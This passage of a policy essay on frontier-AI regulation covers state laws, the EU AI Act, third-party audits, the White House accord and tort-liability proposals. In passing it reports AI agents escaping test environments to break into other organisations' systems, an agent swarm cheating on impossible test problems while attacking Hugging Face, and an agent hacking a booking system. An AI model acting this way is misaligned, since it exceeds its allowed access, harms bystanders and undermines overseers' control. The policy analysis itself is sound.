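| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
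| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In December 2026 California's is therefore the only one of the three in force.

New York's original bill was more ambitious. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise, and Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026. Much of it follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier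 developers taking due care", which implies that openness alone will not make people safe.

New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules as well as enforce them, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, so the state could add to some of its requirements without passing another law. This difference may matter more than the shorter deadline. The source for the higher penalties for repeat violations is a bill summary on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50.

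Illinois went further, requiring every large developer from 2028 to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The state senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

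The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives this auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

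The auditor mainly checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework required, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework would probably pass. METR's agreed scope at OpenAI left a similar gap.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models whatever their revenue. Since 2 August 2025, companies bringing new models to the European market have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, provide necessary information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

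Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

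A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in detail. Under its safety chapter, a company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. The five-day category doesn't require an injury, so it is much closer to the Hugging Face attack than anything in California's definition. Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they can show that a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or have searched for evaluators and found none. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

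Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

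Most of the safety information goes to the AI Office, so the public sees less than these powers might suggest. The Act also applies to models on the European market, so it is unclear how far it covers a research model used only inside an American laboratory. California's quarterly summaries are weaker in other ways, but they explicitly cover internal use.

### What an auditor would see

Publishing documents doesn't show whether a company does what they promise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that better documents will never settle this. A published test result rarely gives the exact conditions of the test, so outsiders can't tell whether it would hold elsewhere. They also can't tell whether the company softened or left out bad results. Some details should stay secret because thieves and attackers could use them, and others mean little to anyone but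 a specialist. The paper proposes audits like those of company accounts, in which an independent expert examines the confidential records and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

An auditor would examine the model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power between projects, and the records of its decisions, and would interview its staff. Computing power is useful to check because a company that claims to take safety seriously should be able to show how much it devotes to safety. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots, a far broader range than the catastrophic risks in the state laws.

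Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, since a model can be dangerous before its release, and a badly run organisation can have a model that looks safe. At OpenAI, testing only the research model could have revealed its skill at hacking, but would not have revealed that the company's teams were failing to share warnings.

Audits can differ greatly in how much they rely on the company's word. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

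At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. This level reflects the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

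AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at either level. The problem is partly technical, because auditors would need ways to verify, for example, that the records they receive are complete and that the model they test is the one the company really uses. For now, even a good audit cannot prove that a company is hiding nothing important. That is a serious limit, but a company would find it much harder to sustain a lie to an auditor who can compare internal records and question staff than to someone who only reads its published reports.

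Audit results also go out of date. A company may change a model, or the software around it, within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep examinations with automatic monitoring and a new review after every major release or serious incident. Illinois requires only one audit a year, so the report could easily describe a model that the company had already replaced.

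Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain from a rule that everyone must buy audits. This is a reason to look closely at who would check the auditors, but it doesn't weaken the point that outsiders can't verify a safety claim from a document the company wrote.

### Evaluators inside the company

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, the first three of which are risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He says Anthropic has long advocated required risk assessments for commercially released models, and he cites SB 53 as an example of such requirements.

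The principles work in stages. A risk assessment commits the company to a statement about how dangerous its model is. Testers and auditors then compare that statement with the evidence. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can notice what nobody thought to include in an assessment or an audit plan.

An evaluator working at OpenAI from May to July might have connected the warnings that separate teams had seen, whereas METR could only reconstruct events afterwards. The evaluator might also have missed the connection, as OpenAI's own managers did, but looking for it would have been their whole job, and they would have had no training deadline to meet.

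Access for evaluators does little for the public unless they can report their findings outside the company. They need a right to report to a regulator, and protection from losing their position when they use it. They could also become too friendly with the people they watch. After only a short visit, METR's team felt some pressure to keep companies willing to invite outsiders, and a year of working alongside staff would increase that pressure.

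Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei reports.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and describes four layers of control:

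- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

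By the time the wording about break-ins appeared, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

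The accord is better designed than the Illinois law in one respect, because its auditors are supposed to judge whether the controls work, not mainly whether the company followed its own paperwork. But nobody can enforce it. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies will write the minimum standards, choose the auditors and receive the results through their own boards. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that this lets them decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

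Amodei also gives the accord too much credit when he likens its measures to embedded evaluators. A company could satisfy the accord's third layer with an auditor who visits once a year and never sees the daily work. The deadlines still have some value, since anyone can check in January whether the six companies have named an auditor. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures might one day become law.

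### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays it. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the work for five years, and then discovers a serious failing. Reporting it makes the firm 40 percentage points more likely to lose the client, an expected cost of $4 million. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody exposes the omission, which would cost it $20 million in claims and lost business. The expected cost of silence is therefore $1 million, so the firm is $3 million better off saying nothing, even if nobody offers it a bribe.

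Illinois bans the most blatant conflicts of interest. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. These rules barely change the incentive in the example. The auditor receives its full fee this year whatever it reports, but the company can still hire a more lenient auditor next year.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with this. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff moving between auditors and developers in either direction would have to wait before starting the new job. Governments would also set up an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. If this body reopened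 enough audits to raise the chance of exposure in the example from 5 to 30 per cent, silence would cost the firm an expected $6 million, which is more than honesty would cost.

Auditors can also have conflicts of interest unrelated to their fees. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that an auditor may have helped design the controls it is judging, or may agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent review of each auditor's work, and reports that state clearly what the auditor did not examine. The accord contains no such standards. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but any report that conceals what the auditor did not examine would mislead readers.

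METR's experience suggests that an auditor that depends on a company for access may go easy on it even if the company doesn't pay it. A legal right of access, like the one in Illinois, removes part of that pressure, because a company that dislikes one auditor's report can't then refuse to be audited, though it can still choose its auditor.

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. In the example, the firm would no longer lose $4 million by reporting the failing, so even a 5 per cent chance of exposure would give it a financial reason to report honestly. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois already has part of such a funding system in law, since it will charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running its law.

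The regulator would need enough competent auditors to choose from, and there are still few. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The companies that signed the accord have given themselves until the end of 2026.

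## The view that developers should pay for the harm they cause

An auditor can report that a developer's safeguards are weak, but the report costs the company little unless somebody acts on it. People who favour liability want developers to pay whenever their models hurt someone. Each precaution a company skipped would then add to the damages it could expect to pay, so it would have a reason to look for good precautions without waiting for an auditor or a regulator to name them.

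Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, developed this idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tort law lets people sue those who injure them, even if they had no contract with them. Weil thinks the main problem with frontier AI is that developers expose other people to risks without bearing the cost. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability addresses this directly. He was replying to the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments brought in proper regulation.

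Weil worries more about harm to bystanders than to a company's own customers, according to *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A customer who dislikes a model can cancel the subscription, but Hugging Face was a bystander that never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, favours the courts because she distrusts the companies' alternatives. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she points out that developers who warn of catastrophe also ask for a new federal agency, preemption (federal law overriding state laws), and immunity from the antitrust laws that stop competitors from colluding. All three would take AI out of ordinary law. She traces these requests partly to Section 230, an American statute that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. She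 argues that it got technology investors used to doing business without the threat of negligence or product claims. She also thinks companies can control a new regulator far more easily than an old body of law, because winning over one agency can't protect a company if every injured person and every state attorney general can sue.

Teachout wants both lawsuits and regulation. She would strengthen existing law first and then add safety laws, and she says product lawsuits brought out information that led to rules on seat belts and labels. Her weakest claim is that investors won't fund products that carry high liability. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies whose chief executives warn of catastrophe. Perhaps they expect courts won't make those companies pay, but even if courts did, shareholders could lose no more than they invested.

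### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the emergency room shuts down for a night, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer. What they have to prove depends on which of three standards the court applies.

Most American tort claims rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and fell short of it, and that the patient died as a result. In practice they need to name a precaution, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning, and prove that a reasonable developer would have taken it and that it would have prevented the attack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, writes in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), "Victims can't prove what they can't see." The family can demand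 documents once the lawsuit is under way, but they have to know what to ask for and pay experts to interpret what they get.

Under product liability, the family tries to show that the model was defective, for example because its design was dangerous or because the developer failed to warn users about a danger. The focus moves from the company's conduct to what it sold, but many American courts ask for proof that a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. Two further problems are specific to AI. Courts are unsure whether a model is a product, as the Institute notes in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). It is also hard to say what would count as a defect in a system made of billions of numbers that nobody can read, as the law article *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) points out.

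Under strict liability, the family has to prove only that the developer's model caused the death, not that the developer was careless. Weil gives two examples of strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, an essay for general readers. Somebody who blasts with dynamite near other people and a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger must both pay for any injuries that result, even if they took reasonable precautions.

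| Standard | What the family must prove | If the developer took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the death | It owes nothing |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the death | It may still have to pay |
| Strict liability | The model caused the death | It still has to pay |

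Causation can be difficult to prove under all three. If a man makes a toxin after asking a chatbot for help, the developer can argue, even under strict liability, that the man would have found the same instructions in a library.

### What the standards do to a company's sums

Suppose a developer can buy a $200 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected harm would fall from $500 million to $100 million, a saving of twice the safeguard's price. Anyone who cared about the combined total of the developer's spending and the expected harm would buy it.

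A court that knew these figures ought to find the developer negligent for not buying the safeguard. The American judge Learned Hand proposed roughly this test in 1947, when he compared the burden of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. But the court may never learn the figures. Suppose victims win only a quarter of the time, because they can't discover which safeguard was missing or prove that it would have worked. The safeguard then saves the company $100 million in expected damages, half of what it costs, so the company doesn't buy it. If the company always has to pay for the harm, the safeguard saves it $400 million, and the company buys it. Victims have to win at least half the time for the safeguard to save the company as much as it costs.

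Strict liability also makes the company pay for the harm that remains after it has taken care. The safeguard still leaves $100 million of expected harm, which a careful company never pays for under negligence. Suppose the model would earn the company $250 million before the cost of the safeguard. Under negligence, with well-informed courts, the company buys the safeguard, expects to keep $50 million and goes ahead, while the public bears twice that amount in expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would expect to lose $50 million, so it would drop the project.

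That is the right result if nobody else gains from the model. But the model might also give the public $200 million of benefits that the company can't charge for, perhaps because other researchers build on it for free. Strict liability would then stop a worthwhile project, because the company would pay for all of the harm but collect only some of the benefits. So someone can accept everything Weil says about bystanders and still want strict liability only where the possible harm is very large. *Rethinking Robot Liability* opposes applying it to every kind of AI harm, and the Institute's own proposal for strict liability covers only catastrophes.

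### Whether AI belongs with dynamite

American courts apply strict liability to activities they call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argued that AI should be treated as one of them in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. He takes his premises from developers, who report that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Some danger to other people's systems will therefore remain however careful everybody is, as it does with blasting or handling nuclear waste.

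Porcaro also sees a practical advantage in strict liability, which spares a judge and jury from having to decide what a responsible developer would have done. In a negligence case, they have to work that out from cutting-edge research. He would let victims recover damages from either the company that hosts a model or the user who sets it to work.

The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument less well than he suggests. OpenAI didn't run its existing monitoring on those tests, which is close to ordinary negligence. The doctrine depends on how much danger remains when a developer does take care, and we can learn little about that from this case. The attack does show how much inside information outsiders needed to identify the missing precaution.

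Porcaro concedes that a court might refuse. The traditional doctrine concerns the risk of physical injury and property damage, whereas most hacking results in financial loss or stolen data. Weil also describes abnormally dangerous activities as uncommon. Using a chatbot is common, but very few companies can train a frontier model, so a court would have to decide which activity it was judging. A legislature could settle both points with a short provision.

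### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures to adopt or alter, would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

The bill covers companies that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, but the draft puts the number in brackets so that each state can choose its own. Investors who don't manage the company's AI work are not liable.

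Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness in 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within twelve months.

Victims can add up the deaths and injuries that a single developer's models cause in separate events over twelve months. This matters for a chatbot that harms people one at a time, because California's definition counts only single incidents and so leaves such harms out. The infrastructure clause sets no minimum loss, so courts would have to decide what "significant" means.

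If several developers worked on the same model, the bill makes them jointly and severally liable, which means that victims can collect the full damages from any one of them. Suppose company A trains a model, company B, also a frontier developer, trains it further, and the result causes $3 billion of harm. A court holds B responsible for two-thirds of it, but B has only $1 billion. The victims can collect all $3 billion from A, which may then claim $2 billion from B but will recover only $1 billion. The rule protects victims when a defendant is bankrupt and makes the richer company cover the shortfall, so A has a reason to find out who is building on its work and whether they can pay.

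A separate rule covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For five years after release, the developer is liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of anything derived from it. This is less strict than the general rule because it covers only foreseeable harm. But during those years the developer can't withdraw the model or see who is running it.

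The Act exempts almost everyone else, including businesses that use or build on a model, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of data and software tools, universities and end users. They lose the exemption if the same managers control both them and the developer, and other laws still apply to them. This simplifies the problem of many hands by placing liability on the few companies that can change the model itself. The exemption can look odd, because someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model is not liable under the Act unless they are also a frontier developer. Victims would have to sue that person under ordinary law.

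Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm could sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of discovering the injury. The state's attorney general could also sue for an injunction or penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for harm to critical infrastructure. The developer couldn't force victims into private arbitration. It also couldn't use a contract to make its customers cover its losses, which the Institute says developers now do routinely.

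The family of the hospital patient would probably get nothing from this bill, because one death and one closed emergency room fall well short of a catastrophe. They would have to prove negligence or a defect instead. The Institute's companion bill for such cases, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and list factors for judging whether a model is defective. Even under both bills, victims of an accident that kills 99 people would have to prove a defect or carelessness, while victims of one that kills 100 would not.

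### The push in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has done more than most politicians to bring the idea to Congress. At a hearing on rogue AI agents that he chaired on 30 September 2026, he summarized his view as "if you break it, you pay for it," Liu reported. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive business practices might already cover OpenAI's conduct, but he expected a lot of confusing case law first. He urged Congress to consider strict liability where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

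Criminal law has a different gap. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, but it is hard to prove what an agent intended or that any human intended what it did. Agents could therefore do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Weil, quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

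The day after the hearing, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

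The Hawley–Murphy bill is narrower than Hawley's slogan. A shopkeeper's rule of "you break it, you pay for it" is strict liability, because the customer pays however carefully they were walking. Under the bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, so victims would still need the inside information that is hard to get in negligence cases. This exemption makes sense for prison sentences, since few people would want to jail an engineer who had been careful, but that reason doesn't apply to compensation.

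Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, relies on product law. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compared AI with a defective toy car that injures a child. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could all bring claims, on grounds that include defective design and failure to warn, according to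 the committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would settle whether a model is a product, but victims would still have the harder job of showing what was wrong with it.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stayed closer to President Trump's position and stressed competition with China, Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The administration speaks favorably of liability, but mainly as an alternative to new rules.

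### Europe's two directives

The European Union has dropped part of its effort to help victims prove their claims. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to hand over data about their systems. If a company had broken its duties, courts would also have presumed that the breach caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement, and confirmed the withdrawal that October, according to AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act Liability*. Negligence claims against developers in the EU therefore still depend on each country's law.

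A second law, the new Product Liability Directive, survived. It applies from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. These provisions give victims in product claims much of the help that the withdrawn directive would have given them in negligence claims.

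The Directive has limits that matter for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. In the hospital example, the patient's family could sue, but the hospital couldn't recover its lost income. Hugging Face couldn't have used the Directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and because most of the agents ran on a research model that never went on sale. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially.

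A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. Developers often say they can't predict what their models will do, so this defence could become important.

### When the harm is larger than the company

This view assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a $3 billion safeguard would cut the chance of that from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose only the $50 billion it has, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $250 million, far less than the safeguard costs.

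Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the damages it would owe. Strict liability doesn't help, because the example already assumes that victims win every time. A bigger award doesn't help either, since the company would go bankrupt whether it owed $50 billion or $1 trillion. In the worst cases there might be no working court to sue in. Weil accepts all this, and thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

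The Institute's bill reserves strict liability for the largest accidents, where a company is least able to pay, and it requires neither insurance nor extra damages after smaller accidents. It should work for accidents costing a few billion dollars, which the largest developers could afford, but it becomes less effective as the harm grows.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. He expects that smaller accidents of the same kind will often come before a catastrophe, and that companies will be able to pay for them. When one happens, the court would award ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss that reflects how much worse the accident could easily have been. Weil would combine this with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's page for his talk *Tort Law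 as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

The same invented company shows how this might work. Suppose the $3 billion safeguard would also cut the chance of a smaller accident, one that does $100 million of damage, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Ordinary compensation gives the company almost no extra reason to buy the safeguard, since cutting the chance by 10 percentage points saves it only $10 million on average. But if the court would add $47.5 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the same cut saves the company another $4.75 billion. With the $250 million from before, the company now saves about $5 billion by buying the safeguard, the same as society does. That is more than the safeguard's price, so the company buys it.

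The example also shows the limits of the idea. The company can only just afford that award. If the chance of the smaller accident were 5 per cent instead of 10, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion to have the same effect, and the company would again be unable to pay. Weil's method works only if warning accidents are fairly common and companies can survive them. If a catastrophe happens without an earlier accident, the court has no case in which to award punitive damages beforehand.

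### Whether courts could apply the formula

Current American law would make such an award hard to obtain. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that had merely been unlucky wouldn't face them. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in the example is 475 times the compensation. One precedent does support Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that award was $10 million, and a judge might hesitate to apply the same reasoning to one of $47.5 billion.

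In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names two shortcomings of current law, the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence. He describes his proposals as much more controversial than his account of the existing law.

Even if a legislature removed these obstacles, someone would still have to estimate the risk. The $47.5 billion award depends on knowing that the safeguard reduces the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If a jury believed the true figure was a twentieth of a point, it would award $4.75 billion. Buying the safeguard would then save the company only about $735 million, so the company would not buy it. A jury whose estimate was ten times too high would award $475 billion and bankrupt the company over a $100 million accident. AI experts disagree by at least this much, and each side would hire experts whose estimates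 helped its case.

A fixed multiple would be easier to apply but too weak. If the law allowed punitive damages of ten times the compensation, the award would be $1 billion, and buying the $3 billion safeguard would save the company only about $360 million.

The company might also train its models to avoid the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do nothing about the large one. Weil grants in a reply to readers that liability could give companies strong incentives "to eliminate warning shots" without reducing the catastrophic risk very much. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the larger danger.

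That condition is sensible, and in some cases a court could apply it. OpenAI had two ways to make another attack on Hugging Face less likely. It could monitor its agents' reasoning during tests, which would probably also help to catch a more dangerous agent. Or it could remove the impossible problems from the test, which would take away one reason to cheat but leave the next model no safer. A judge with METR's report could see the difference. Putting a figure on that difference would be much harder, because the judge would need to know how likely a similar swarm is to do something catastrophic, and would have only forecasts such as Amodei's as evidence.

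Very large awards for small accidents would also give companies a reason to hide the accidents. Hugging Face itself noticed the attack, but the victim of a less noticeable intrusion may never know whom to sue. Weil's proposal therefore needs reporting duties and inspection, because otherwise the companies that report honestly would pay the most.

The idea still has some use. If a developer thought there was even a one-in-ten chance of a multibillion-dollar award after a minor break-in, it would probably watch its agents more closely. Courts can create that pressure without getting the figure right. But for liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy, as Weil proposes, awards would have to match the danger, and courts can't ensure that.

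### Open models and the developers' customers

Strict liability gained support in the autumn of 2026, and so did the objections to it. In the Fortune article *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) lists three drawbacks: strict liability might not work, it could curtail the development of open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The judgment-proof problem, in which a company can't pay the damages it owes, is a strong reason to take the first seriously. The other two follow from how a company would try to limit its liability.

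A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot watch for misuse, cut off a dangerous customer or raise its prices to cover the risk, as one that sells access can, and it may earn nothing from the people who download the weights. Under the Institute's bill, it would face five years of claims over versions it has never seen. Many companies would stop publishing. Researchers who study the models' inner workings would have fewer models to examine, and small firms would depend more on a few large suppliers. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent.

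It may still be right to make open-source developers pay for the harm their models cause. Bryan Choi, a law professor, argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) that giving something away doesn't excuse carelessness. Courts once exempted charities from paying for the injuries they caused but have since abandoned that rule, and Choi thinks an exemption for open-source AI would bring it back. But his argument is about the duty to take care, so it doesn't show that a careful publisher should pay for what strangers do with its model.

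The rule may also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which a British security firm got to describe terrorist plots and biological weapons, according to 葉. An American court could rule against a company like Moonshot, but collecting the money would be hard if the company kept its assets in China. The rule might therefore remove American open models from the market and leave the Chinese ones.

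Suppose a start-up pays a developer $2 million a year to use its model, and the start-up's product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. If the developer must pay for that disaster, its expected damages from this customer are $5 million a year. The developer can refuse the business, charge at least $5 million a year, or build the same product itself, which lets it control the safeguards and keep all of the revenue. The Institute's bill would make building the product itself more attractive, because the developer could no longer write a contract that made the start-up share the loss.

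The start-up should pay more if its product is that dangerous, but a developer usually can't tell its careful customers from its careless ones. It would therefore charge them all for the average risk or turn whole industries away. Exempting customers from liability also weakens their reason to take care, which matters because they often know best how their products could go wrong.

Splitting the cost of harm among the parties involved would preserve more of everyone's incentive to prevent it, but it brings back the problem of many hands. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The company that trained the model, the company that turned it into an agent, the cloud provider and the man could each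 be partly to blame, and a court would have to decide how much each owes.

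## The view that dangerous systems should need permission first

People who favour permission want developers to show that a dangerous system is safe before they train, use or release it. They argue that some harms are beyond repair or compensation, so a rule that applies only afterwards comes too late. A court can divide the cost of a hacked booking system among everyone at fault, but it can do nothing comparable after an engineered pandemic, or after an AI system that nobody can switch off has spread across the internet.

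### The argument and what it depends on

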